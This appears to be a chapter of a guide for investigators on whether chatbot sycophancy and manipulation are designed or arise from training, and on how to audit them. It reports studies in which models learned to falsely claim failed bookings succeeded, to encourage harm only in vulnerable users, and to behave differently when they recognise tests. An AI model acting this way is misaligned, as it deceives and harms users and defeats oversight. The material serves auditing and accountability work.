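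Changing the balance between reward signals can have the same effect. Suppose β is 0.02 and the company also uses an accuracy signal that lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.09. The net advantage of flattery is 0.01, and the flattering share rises from 20% to 29%. If someone halves the weight of the accuracy signal, the net advantage becomes 0.055 and the share rises to 80%. Adding a signal that favours agreement has a similar effect. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that its April update to ChatGPT had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

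The formula also limits what a company can blame on the reward. Training of this kind reweights answers that the reference model could already give. If one answer in a thousand is flattering at first, about 13% are after training at β = 0.02, but if none are at first, the share stays at zero. So if the reward signal produced pleas to stay, an earlier version of the model should usually have produced a few of them. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because it stops before reaching the exact solution, and a company may repeat it many times, each time starting from the last result.

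Strong optimisation can also make an assistant sycophantic when the company has checked its reward model and doesn't expect it. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimisation, whether sycophancy grows depends on the average rewards for agreeing with users and for correcting them. Under strong optimisation, the few highest-scoring answers matter much more. A reward model may score agreement lower on average but give its highest scores to a few agreeable answers, and strong optimisation will then push the assistant towards those answers.

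### How strongly real raters and reward models favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's human preference data. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and then used those features to predict which answer raters had chosen. A single feature could shift the probability by up to about six percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also favored truthful answers. A six-point shift from an even split gives a preference of 56 to 44, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, more than twice the gap in the example above.

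Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures apply to unusually polished sycophantic answers. Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning against the reward model progressed, but another model did so less often when the researchers drew up to 32 of its answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

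Later work suggests that raters' bias towards agreeable answers does exist but varies between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human preferences. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made mistaken moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. A company's choice of raters therefore affects how much flattery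 the reward model learns to favour.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models also favour agreement on some questions and not others. For each question, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then drew several answers from a chat model and kept the one that scored highest. As they drew more answers, the ones they kept became more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. A model trained with such a reward model can flatter users about one topic and correct them about another, and that pattern doesn't show that anyone chose the topics.

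Companies can also replace some of the raters with a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write rubrics for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model for 1,000 steps on each of 20 such rubrics, and again on 20 that prioritised the opposite quality. Models trained on the first set wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the second set. The gap grew from a third of a percentage point after ten steps to three points after 1,000. The effect was modest even though the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it, and among 20 qualities picked at random, some increased wrongful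 agreement and others reduced it.

Such a rubric is hard to classify. If an employee read and approved the line about avoiding corrections, the resulting flattery is a specified behaviour. If a model wrote the rubric and nobody read it, the flattery is an unnoticed side effect, even though the company's written scoring rules required it.

### Sycophancy that precedes the raters

The raters may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on each of three small models whose developers had published the version from each stage of training, which gave nine comparisons. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest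 increases came from a later stage that rewards a model for answers a computer can check, which nobody would choose as a way to make a model sycophantic. That stage made one model, OLMo 3, more likely to echo the user's opinions, by 11.7 points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of fine-tuning data may matter more than human preferences. If so, the cause lies closer to the company, which picks the data. However, other models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the data for these three models, so some of the flattery in the examples may have come from raters at another company. The study also concerns models trained on fixed sets of preferences, so it is weak evidence about a company that keeps optimising its model on live users' reactions.

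Part of the disagreement comes from treating sycophancy as one thing. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Every model that had only been pretrained already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable person's. But these models mostly kept their answer when the user just objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave in more often. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models often gave in too, but their simulated users escalated from simple objections to arguments and citations. So a company may be right that its model learned deference from ordinary text, but wrong to say the same about its tendency to give in when a user simply objects.

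A product can also become more sycophantic without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, 14 models wrongly agreed with the user an average of 7 percentage points more often. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### Training on users' reactions

Agreeing too readily is a mild form of manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for more serious forms. They started with a version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, they trained the model on this feedback and then collected more. Nobody instructed the model to deceive or manipulate.

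In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described urges to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded the assistant for encouraging those urges. Within a few rounds of training it did so, even though its earlier training had taught it the opposite.

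The most important result for an investigator is that the model learned to give harmful replies to only a small minority of users. Williams and colleagues made 98% of the simulated therapy users respond well to sound advice and only 2% respond well to harmful encouragement. The model used the background information it received to tell the two groups apart, then gave appropriate advice to the 98% and harmful encouragement to the 2%. In one pair of examples, an independent user and a gullible user send almost the same message, and only the gullible user gets a harmful reply. The result held even when the background did not say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

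Training can produce a model that manipulates only a small minority of users, because the formula for the trained model applies to each message x separately. If the model can distinguish the vulnerable 2% of users from everyone else, the reward from the other 98% doesn't protect them. In practice, the model also needs enough examples to learn the difference.

Attempts to prevent the manipulation sometimes made it harder to see. In one attempt, safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, but the harmful behaviour fell only a little. In another, a second model removed conversations it judged harmful before they could be used for training. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers had only been trying to make the assistant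 honest, though an outsider might take the result for a deliberate effort to avoid detection. Williams and colleagues also report that standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a later study that also used exploitable simulated users, found that safety training could reduce or increase the harm depending on the design of the environment.

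Williams and colleagues let the models reason in a private scratchpad before answering, although the training had not used one. The models almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and quite often they were willing to deceive the user for that purpose. Because the model wrote this reasoning, it isn't evidence of what anyone at the company wanted, even though it can look like a plan to manipulate. Williams and colleagues also point out that it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

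This experiment shows that targeted manipulation can arise without a planner, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in real products. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the prompts that made some users exploitable. They argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback as the exploitable ones did. That condition is plausible but needs checking for each product.

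### Training to win an audience

A company may reward a model for sales or attention instead of ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

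The trained models' output won more often and, on most measures, was less honest. After the second kind of training, Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Harmful content increased in every comparison but one of the ten: disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

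The paper's abstract makes these effects sound larger by giving relative increases, such as "188.6% more disinformation" in Qwen's posts. For sales and elections, it also pairs a performance gain from one training run with a rise in harm from another. Anyone who cites the study in a proceeding should use the absolute rates. Some of the recorded harm may also be plain error. In one example of disinformation, a post gives a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said "at least 78".

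The study still matters for proving intent, because El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. A system prompt forbidding deception shows that the company didn't ask for deception in that prompt, but its training may have rewarded deception anyway. El and Zou also checked the sales result with real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing to people, but it doesn't test whether the deceptive descriptions were the ones they preferred.

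### Why sophistication does not prove design

Training can produce selective and sometimes subtle manipulation that nobody planned. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a thumbs-up signal and a few exploitable users were enough. When older software singled out lonely users, it was reasonable to infer design, because a programmer had to write the rule that picked them out. When a chatbot finds the right words for a lonely user and behaves impeccably with everyone else, someone may have planned the manipulation or training may have rewarded it. Skill and precise targeting are to be expected in either case, so by themselves they do little to show which happened.

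Training can give commercial products habits that nobody intended. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins much more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to a reward signal that accidentally favoured such creatures, used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. A manipulative habit could spread in the same way, so it could be an accident even if it appears in a part of the product where nobody rewarded it.

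An investigator can check the claim that a behaviour "came out of training", and she need not accept it if the company doesn't identify the data or reward responsible. If the claim is true, something in the training data or the reward must have favoured the behaviour, and the behaviour should have become more common as training went on. If a companion app's pleas appear only to users whose subscription is about to expire, the company needs to explain how the model could have had access to the date and what reward depended on it.

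### The choice of reward

Even when nobody at a company planned the manipulation, the company helped cause it through its decisions about training and release. People there decided whether to reward thumbs up, sales or returning users, how heavily to weigh each signal, how hard to optimise and which version to release. These decisions don't show that anyone wanted manipulation, and whether it was a foreseen side effect depends on what those people expected.

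Developers sometimes state both the commercial reason for a reward and its danger. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when users of a live product would give an answer a "Love" reaction. One reason they gave for using these reactions was that they correlated with long-term user retention. They also warned that the reward alone would overweight a positive tone, so they combined it with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. A company that read that warning and used the reward without the checks could hardly claim that it did not foresee the resulting flattery.

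A company that starts training on thumbs-up ratings today has much less excuse for being surprised by flattery than one that did so in 2022, because research published since then has documented the risk. Sharma and colleagues linked human ratings to sycophancy in October 2023, and Williams and colleagues showed in November 2024 that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation. By September 2026, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) stated as background that badly chosen rewards are "well known" to produce such problems, and that optimising for users' immediate satisfaction can promote dependence.

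Published research helps to show what a careful company would have expected, which is the test in negligence law. It does not show that anyone at a particular company had read it, although that is easier to infer for Anthropic and Meta, whose own researchers wrote some of the papers. The research must also cover the behaviour in question. These studies measured false agreement, harmful encouragement and deceptive claims, but none rewarded a model for longer sessions and then tested how it responded when a user said goodbye. To show that a company foresaw its chatbot pleading with users to stay, a regulator will therefore need evidence more specific to the product, such as a warning from the company's own staff.

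## Measuring the behaviour from outside

Before asking why a chatbot pleads with users who are leaving, an auditor has to show that it does, and how often. She can do this without the company's help by holding many conversations with the product and counting how often it pleads. The count depends on how she defines pleading, what her test users write and who scores the replies. Changing only the scorer can double the reported rate.

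### DarkBench

An early benchmark (a standard set of tests) for dark patterns in language models shows most of the steps and several of the pitfalls. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote example prompts by hand for six categories of behaviour, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results, leaving 660 prompts. They sent each prompt once to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three models then judged whether each reply contained the dark pattern.

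| Category | What counts | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Making the maker's own products look better than rivals' | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Implying that the chatbot is a person | 18% | 40% | 35% |
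| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as an essay in favour of starvation diets | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| Average | | 32% | 43% | 48% |

The paper's main finding, that dark patterns appeared in 48% of conversations, is based on GPT-4o's ratings. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the same replies, the figure was 32%. The comparison between developers depends less on the choice of judge. With GPT-4o as judge, Anthropic's four models scored between 30% and 36%, and the other ten between 48% and 61%. The other two judges also gave all four Anthropic models lower scores than the rest.

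The average also combines manipulation with other harms. A model that writes an essay praising starvation diets on request may do harm, but it has not manipulated the person who asked, so an auditor should report each category separately. The 14 models are old by now. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 10 categories, 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and nearly 40 models.

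### A definition that two raters can share

In one DarkBench prompt for user retention, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to writes "i could really use a friend right now". Almost any sympathetic reply would foster a sense of friendship. Much of the 77% may therefore be warmth that the user asked for rather than manipulation.

A workable definition specifies what to count and what to leave out. For pleading when a user says goodbye, it might be "After the user says she is leaving, the reply claims to be hurt, blames her, or withholds something to make her stay. 'Take care, come back any time' does not count." For long conversations, the definition must also cover how to rate a chatbot that pleads and then apologises two messages later.

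The auditor can test a definition by having two people apply it separately. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, did this for an experiment in which a chatbot was instructed to use dark patterns at certain turns. Two of the researchers each judged 150 of its messages without seeing which ones were scripted to contain a dark pattern. They agreed 90.7% of the time on whether a message contained one.

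Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each coder flagged about 31% of the messages, and two people flagging 31% at random would agree about 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.907 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.78

Kappa corrects the agreement rate between raters for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This correction matters most for rare behaviours. On DarkBench's sycophancy category, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human raters 89% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27 because most replies contained no sycophancy and were easy to agree on.

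Raters should also know how the product's users normally talk. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out, praise that seems manipulative in American English may be ordinary politeness elsewhere.

### Conversations that don't ask for the behaviour

Kran and colleagues wrote their prompts to draw out dark patterns. In one, a user who has left an abusive relationship asks, "Could you be my rock through this?" Such prompts help find weaknesses by showing what a model will do when invited, but they are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary conversations. An auditor who types "I'm leaving now, will you miss me?" partly invites the chatbot to plead with her to stay. She should also test plain goodbyes and report those results separately, and run matching conversations in which nobody leaves, to see whether the chatbot is just as clingy when no one is saying goodbye.

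Single prompts are easy to run and identical for every model, but a plea to stay may depend on an hour of earlier conversation, and a chatbot that behaves well at first may give way under pressure. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, therefore had a language model play the user for up to six turns. Their test covers 809 good and bad behaviours, each with three scenarios in a teenage and an adult version. The scenario fixes what the simulated user tries to do at certain turns, such as pressing for a straight answer, but not the exact wording. This keeps the test similar for every chatbot while letting the simulated user respond to what each one writes.

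The October 2026 results cover ten models, which avoided the harmful behaviours in 53.1% of conversations on average, ranging from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. On twelve behaviours linked to emotional dependence, the average was 35.0%, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, reached 59.7%. Models avoided excessive flattery in 36.7% of conversations, pet names in 13.3%, and attempts to draw the user back into conversation in 1.7%.

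The last figure, 1.7%, represents one passing conversation out of 60, since each behaviour was tested on ten models in three scenarios and at two ages. When nearly every model fails, the definition of the behaviour may be too broad. This one covers messages that may solicit "continued interaction", which could include a closing offer of more help. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want a further audit of another group of behaviours, which no model ever avoided.

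Outside experts also checked a sample. The automated judge matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases, but on the four behaviours that several experts had rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. Rates for the most disputed behaviours can therefore only be approximate.

These are stress tests, in which the simulated user tries to make the chatbot fail. Reviewers thought the user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they sampled. A regulator therefore can't estimate the number of violations by multiplying the failure rate from these tests by the number of users. She needs a random sample of real conversations, either from the company or from users who agree to share theirs.

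### Repeated tests of a product that changes

Kran and colleagues collected one reply per prompt at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable next word nearly every time. This makes a test easier to repeat, but consumer products usually keep some randomness. If a chatbot responds to 20% of goodbyes by pleading with the user to stay, a test at temperature zero may never show it.

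The auditor should send each message many times, with the product's normal settings. If pleas follow 5% of goodbyes, there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts will show none, and about a 5% chance that 60 attempts will show none. So if she sees no pleas in 60 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. Sixty copies of one goodbye are also weaker evidence than 60 different goodbyes, because a quirk of the wording affects all the copies. For this reason, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues grouped all the conversations about one behaviour together when calculating margins of error.

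An average over all users can hide harm to a small minority, like the 2% of simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. An auditor who suspects such harm should write separate conversations for lonely or gullible users and report the rate for them alone.

Companies update chat assistants often, sometimes without an announcement, and an A/B test can give two accounts different versions on the same day. A difference between Monday's results and Friday's may therefore reflect a new model. The auditor should record the date, account, region and app version for every conversation, and mix the conditions she is comparing instead of running one after the other. She can also send the same set of messages at the start and end of the study. If those results shift, the product has probably changed.

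Memory causes a different problem. If she says goodbye 50 times from one account, the chatbot may remember the earlier conversations, so its replies would no longer be independent of each other. Using a new account for each conversation avoids this, but it misses any behaviour that develops as the chatbot stores more information about a user, such as the extra agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. It is best to test both new accounts and accounts with a prepared history, and to record what that history contains.

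### Correcting for the judge's errors

Human raters cannot read tens of thousands of replies, so most audits use a model as the judge. Suppose it flags 30% of a chatbot's replies to goodbyes as pleas. People have labelled a separate sample, which shows that the judge catches 90% of true pleas and wrongly flags 10% of clean replies. If θ is the true share of pleas, the flags come from two sources:

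0.30 = 0.90 × θ + 0.10 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25

The true rate is 25%, so 250 of 1,000 replies are pleas. The judge catches 225 of them and wrongly flags 75 of the 750 clean replies, for 300 flags in all. Because a quarter of the flags are wrong, a person should read any flagged reply before it goes into a complaint.

This correction comes from medical screening, where it is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for its margin of error. If the judge's error rates come from 100 labelled pleas and 100 labelled clean replies, the 95% interval in our example runs from about 17% to 31%. Most of that width comes from the small labelled sample, so the auditor would narrow the interval more by adding human labels than by running more conversations.

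The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. If the judge catches 60% of pleas and wrongly flags 40% of clean replies, the correction divides by the difference, 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the answer by five. The correction can also make comparisons misleading, because a judge may be more accurate on one chatbot's style than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions and found that using one set of judge error rates for both could reverse the result, with apparently high confidence. An auditor comparing a chatbot before and after an update should therefore have people label replies from each version. Even then, a small difference may depend on a few labels. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing seven labels out of 600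 erased the difference between two sets of replies.

Rare behaviours are the hardest to measure. If only 2% of replies are pleas, the judge in our example flags 116 replies in 1,000, and 98 of those flags are wrong. Even a much more accurate judge can produce many false flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 is a true case and the judge wrongly flags one clean item in 1,000, about half the flags are false. Missed cases are just as much of a problem for a company that points to a clean report. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the problems in long conversations. A flag rate of zero from such a judge doesn't show that the behaviour is absent, so someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged replies.

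The labelled sample should also come from the product under audit. The classifier that Poonsiriwong and colleagues used agreed with their script on 92% of turns when they selected it, but on about 80% during the experiment, mainly because it flagged more of the turns that had no scripted dark pattern.

### What users notice

Complaints are a poor substitute for these tests. In the AI Watchdog experiment, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that used a dark pattern at ten set points. For instance, it warmly described a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative. Participants could flag any suspicious message with a click, yet 80% flagged none of the ten. Overall, participants flagged 4% of the sycophantic messages and followed the advice in 77% of them.

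People who received no help followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who saw a brief warning they could dismiss. The share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%.

Every group talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have taken the same advice from a neutral one, and the 71.7% can't be read as the effect of manipulation. Participants also didn't have to pay for the hotel. A regulator who must prove that a technique distorted people's decisions, as under the EU's AI Act, would want an experiment that randomly assigns people to a chatbot with or without the manipulation.

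### Patterns that hint at purpose

Tests like these measure what a chatbot does, but some results also suggest that someone intended the behaviour. Those results have innocent explanations too, which the auditor can often check from outside.

Suppose the pleas follow 2% of ordinary goodbyes but 40% of messages about cancelling a subscription. The developer may have designed the chatbot to protect revenue, but the chatbot may also be responding to unhappiness, which people often express when they cancel, or it may have learned from customer-service transcripts in which agents try to keep the customer. To test this, the auditor can send the same plain goodbye from two accounts that differ only in whether the subscription is about to lapse. If the lapsing account still gets more pleas, the app is probably passing the subscription status to the model, though the developer might supply it only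 so that the chatbot can answer billing questions. Comparing the app with the bare model can further narrow down the cause.

A chatbot that favours its maker's products also seems to serve a purpose. In DarkBench, GPT-4o judged that GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of replies and Mistral 7B in 1%. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but they tested only replies, which cannot establish design. OpenAI's models may recommend ChatGPT because the text they learned from discusses it more than its rivals. When asked for the best chatbot, Meta's Llama 3 70B described LLaMA at length but was wrong about what the name stands for, an error that would be unlikely in a scripted advertisement. A useful check is to ask rival companies' models the same question. If they also recommend ChatGPT, its popularity is the more likely explanation.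 The judge should come from a company unconnected to the models being tested, because Gemini rated Google's own models leniently for brand bias.

Worse treatment of a vulnerable group can look like targeting. In ImpactBench, the share of conversations in which models gave emotional support without encouraging dependence was 20 percentage points lower for teenagers than for adults. With 30 conversations for each age, the difference is six conversations. The simulated teenagers also faced different circumstances and wrote different messages, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that their design does not isolate age as the cause. To test for targeting, the auditor would have to change only the stated age in otherwise identical conversations.

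If hundreds of users receive the same plea to stay, word for word, an employee may have written it. However, a model running with little randomness also repeats itself, and training can give it stock phrases, as with ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. The auditor can test for a prewritten message by varying the user's reason for leaving. A prewritten message will stay the same whether the user is going to bed or to a funeral, while a generated one will usually adapt.

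The most suspicious pattern is a behaviour that disappears when someone tests for it. A company could arrange this by treating accounts that look like auditors' differently. But models increasingly recognise test conversations by themselves, and may behave differently in them even if nobody at the company intended it. An auditor can make her conversations more like real ones, with typing errors, changes of subject and an ordinary account history, and see whether the behaviour returns. If it does, the chatbot is responding to signs of testing, but the test doesn't show whether the company intended that.

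## Tracing the behaviour to instructions, training or the app

Once an auditor has shown that a chat assistant pleads with departing users, she can look for the cause by changing the instructions, the training or the app one at a time and keeping the others the same. If the pleas become rarer when she removes the system prompt, the prompt contributes to them. She can make a few of these comparisons from an ordinary account, but for the others she needs the company's help or an order that compels it.

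| Comparison | What differs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The app against the same model through the developer interface | Everything the company adds around the model | An ordinary account and a developer account |
| With and without the system prompt | The standing instructions | The exact prompt and the app's own model, so usually the company |
| With and without memory | What the app has stored about the user | An ordinary account if users can switch memory off, but the company to see exactly what the model receives |
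| One version against the next | Whatever the update changed | Both versions, so usually the company once it has withdrawn the old one |
| Before and after fine-tuning | One stage of training | Saved copies of the model from each stage |

### The app and the developer interface

Many companies sell access to their models through an API, which lets programmers send messages to a model without using the consumer app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the app and the API for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent each question to both within seconds of each other, with memory switched off. One test used 100 pairs of posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Each pair presented a dispute from opposite sides, so a model that sides with the poster both times is being sycophantic.

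Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both posters in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app, so an audit that used only the API would have understated the app rate by about half. The average across the seven systems was 21% through the API and 33% in the app, although GPT-5.3 Instant was, if anything, slightly less sycophantic in the app.

This comparison shows that something about the app matters, but it doesn't identify which part. Besides a system prompt, the app may have its own settings and filters, and it may run a different model under the same name. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to their API requests for five of the systems. The average gap between app and API scores across all nine benchmarks went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real prompts could matter more than this result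 suggests.

The effect of the app can also reverse when the model changes. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user brought up conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudo-science. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat more in the app. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared health answers from ChatGPT and the API, and reports that several of the differences changed direction with the model. An auditor therefore can't assume that if an app made one model clingier, it will do the same to the next.

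### Removing the system prompt

Suppose a companion app's maker lets an auditor run its current model with and without the system prompt. She holds 400 conversations in each condition, all ending with a plain goodbye. The app pleads with the user in 120 of the 400 conversations with the prompt (30%) and in 40 of the 400 without it (10%). The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is:

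√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.027

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 to 25 points. (It would be wider if she had reused a few scripts many times.) Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and since only the prompt changed, it causes a good part of the pleading.

The result doesn't show what the prompt's author intended. The prompt might contain the line "Sound hurt when the user leaves", in which case the pleas are a specified behaviour and reading the prompt would have been nearly enough to establish that. But it might only say "You are Mia, a warm and devoted friend." Whoever wrote that may have wanted a pleasant character and never considered that the model might portray a devoted friend as hurt by a goodbye. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite similar evidence from training, a study in which training models to be warm could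 make them less accurate and more sycophantic. When an instruction looks harmless, the auditor has to use drafts, test results and the accounts of the people involved to find out whether anyone expected the pleas or saw them later.

She can at least find out which line is responsible by removing one sentence at a time. Replacing the whole prompt with a neutral one of similar length also helps. With no prompt at all, the model may have no cue to act as a friend, and the 10% might partly reflect that unusual situation.

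The prompt cannot explain the remaining 10%, because those 40 pleas appeared without it. They may come from fine-tuning, from pretraining, or from something else in the app, such as stored memories. They may also differ from the other pleas both in how they arose and in how the law treats them. A developer might have used the prompt to tell the model to express hurt feelings, without knowing that it already pleaded when the prompt was absent. The company would then have both a specified behaviour and an unnoticed side effect, and deleting the prompt would fix only the specified behaviour.

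It is tempting to conclude that the prompt is responsible for two-thirds of the pleas and training for one-third. That would be a mistake, because the two can reinforce each other. Suppose the company has also kept a copy of the model from before its last round of fine-tuning, and the auditor tests that too:

| | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2% | 10% |
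| After fine-tuning | 10% | 30% |

The prompt adds 8 points on the older model, and fine-tuning adds 8 points when there is no prompt. If the two effects added up, the finished product would plead in 18% of conversations, but it does so in 30%. The other 12 points appear only when the prompt and the fine-tuning are both present, so they cannot be assigned to either one. The auditor should report all four figures. She can still say that removing the prompt from the finished product would cut the pleas from 30% to 10%, which is often what a regulator needs to know when ordering a remedy.

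### Switching memory on and off

Memory can have a large effect on sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Of the kinds of context tested, stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems produced more sycophancy than simply giving the model its earlier conversations, and that much of the increase arose when the software extracted facts to store.

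An auditor should test at least three conditions: no history, the full text of earlier conversations, and the app's stored summary of them. If pleas increase only with the summary, she should ask for the instructions that tell the software what to store. A note that the user "has nobody else to talk to" could be there because someone wanted the app to use it, or because the software stores everything personal.

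A fourth condition, which gives the model a stranger's history, can show whether its behaviour depends on details about this particular user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a previous conversation full of personal detail made models wrongly agree more often, even when the conversation came from a different person. Long analytical text made them do so slightly less often. If a stranger's history produces as many pleas as the user's own, the app is probably responding to intimacy in general rather than exploiting this user's weaknesses.

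### Comparing versions and stages of training

When a behaviour appears after an update, the natural test is to run the old version beside the new one. If the update changed both the model and the system prompt, the company can also run the new model with the old prompt and the old model with the new prompt. Outsiders usually can't do this, and may not know that an update has happened. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with results that another project had obtained through the same API endpoint in August. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. By October the protective behaviour was far more common, although the endpoint's name had not changed.

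An investigator should ask the company early on to preserve every version of the assistant from the period in dispute, including its weights, system prompts, reward models and app settings. If the company has already deleted a version, she has to rely on stored conversations and any tests the company ran at the time. She can replay the users' old messages to a newer model, but that only shows how the newer model behaves.

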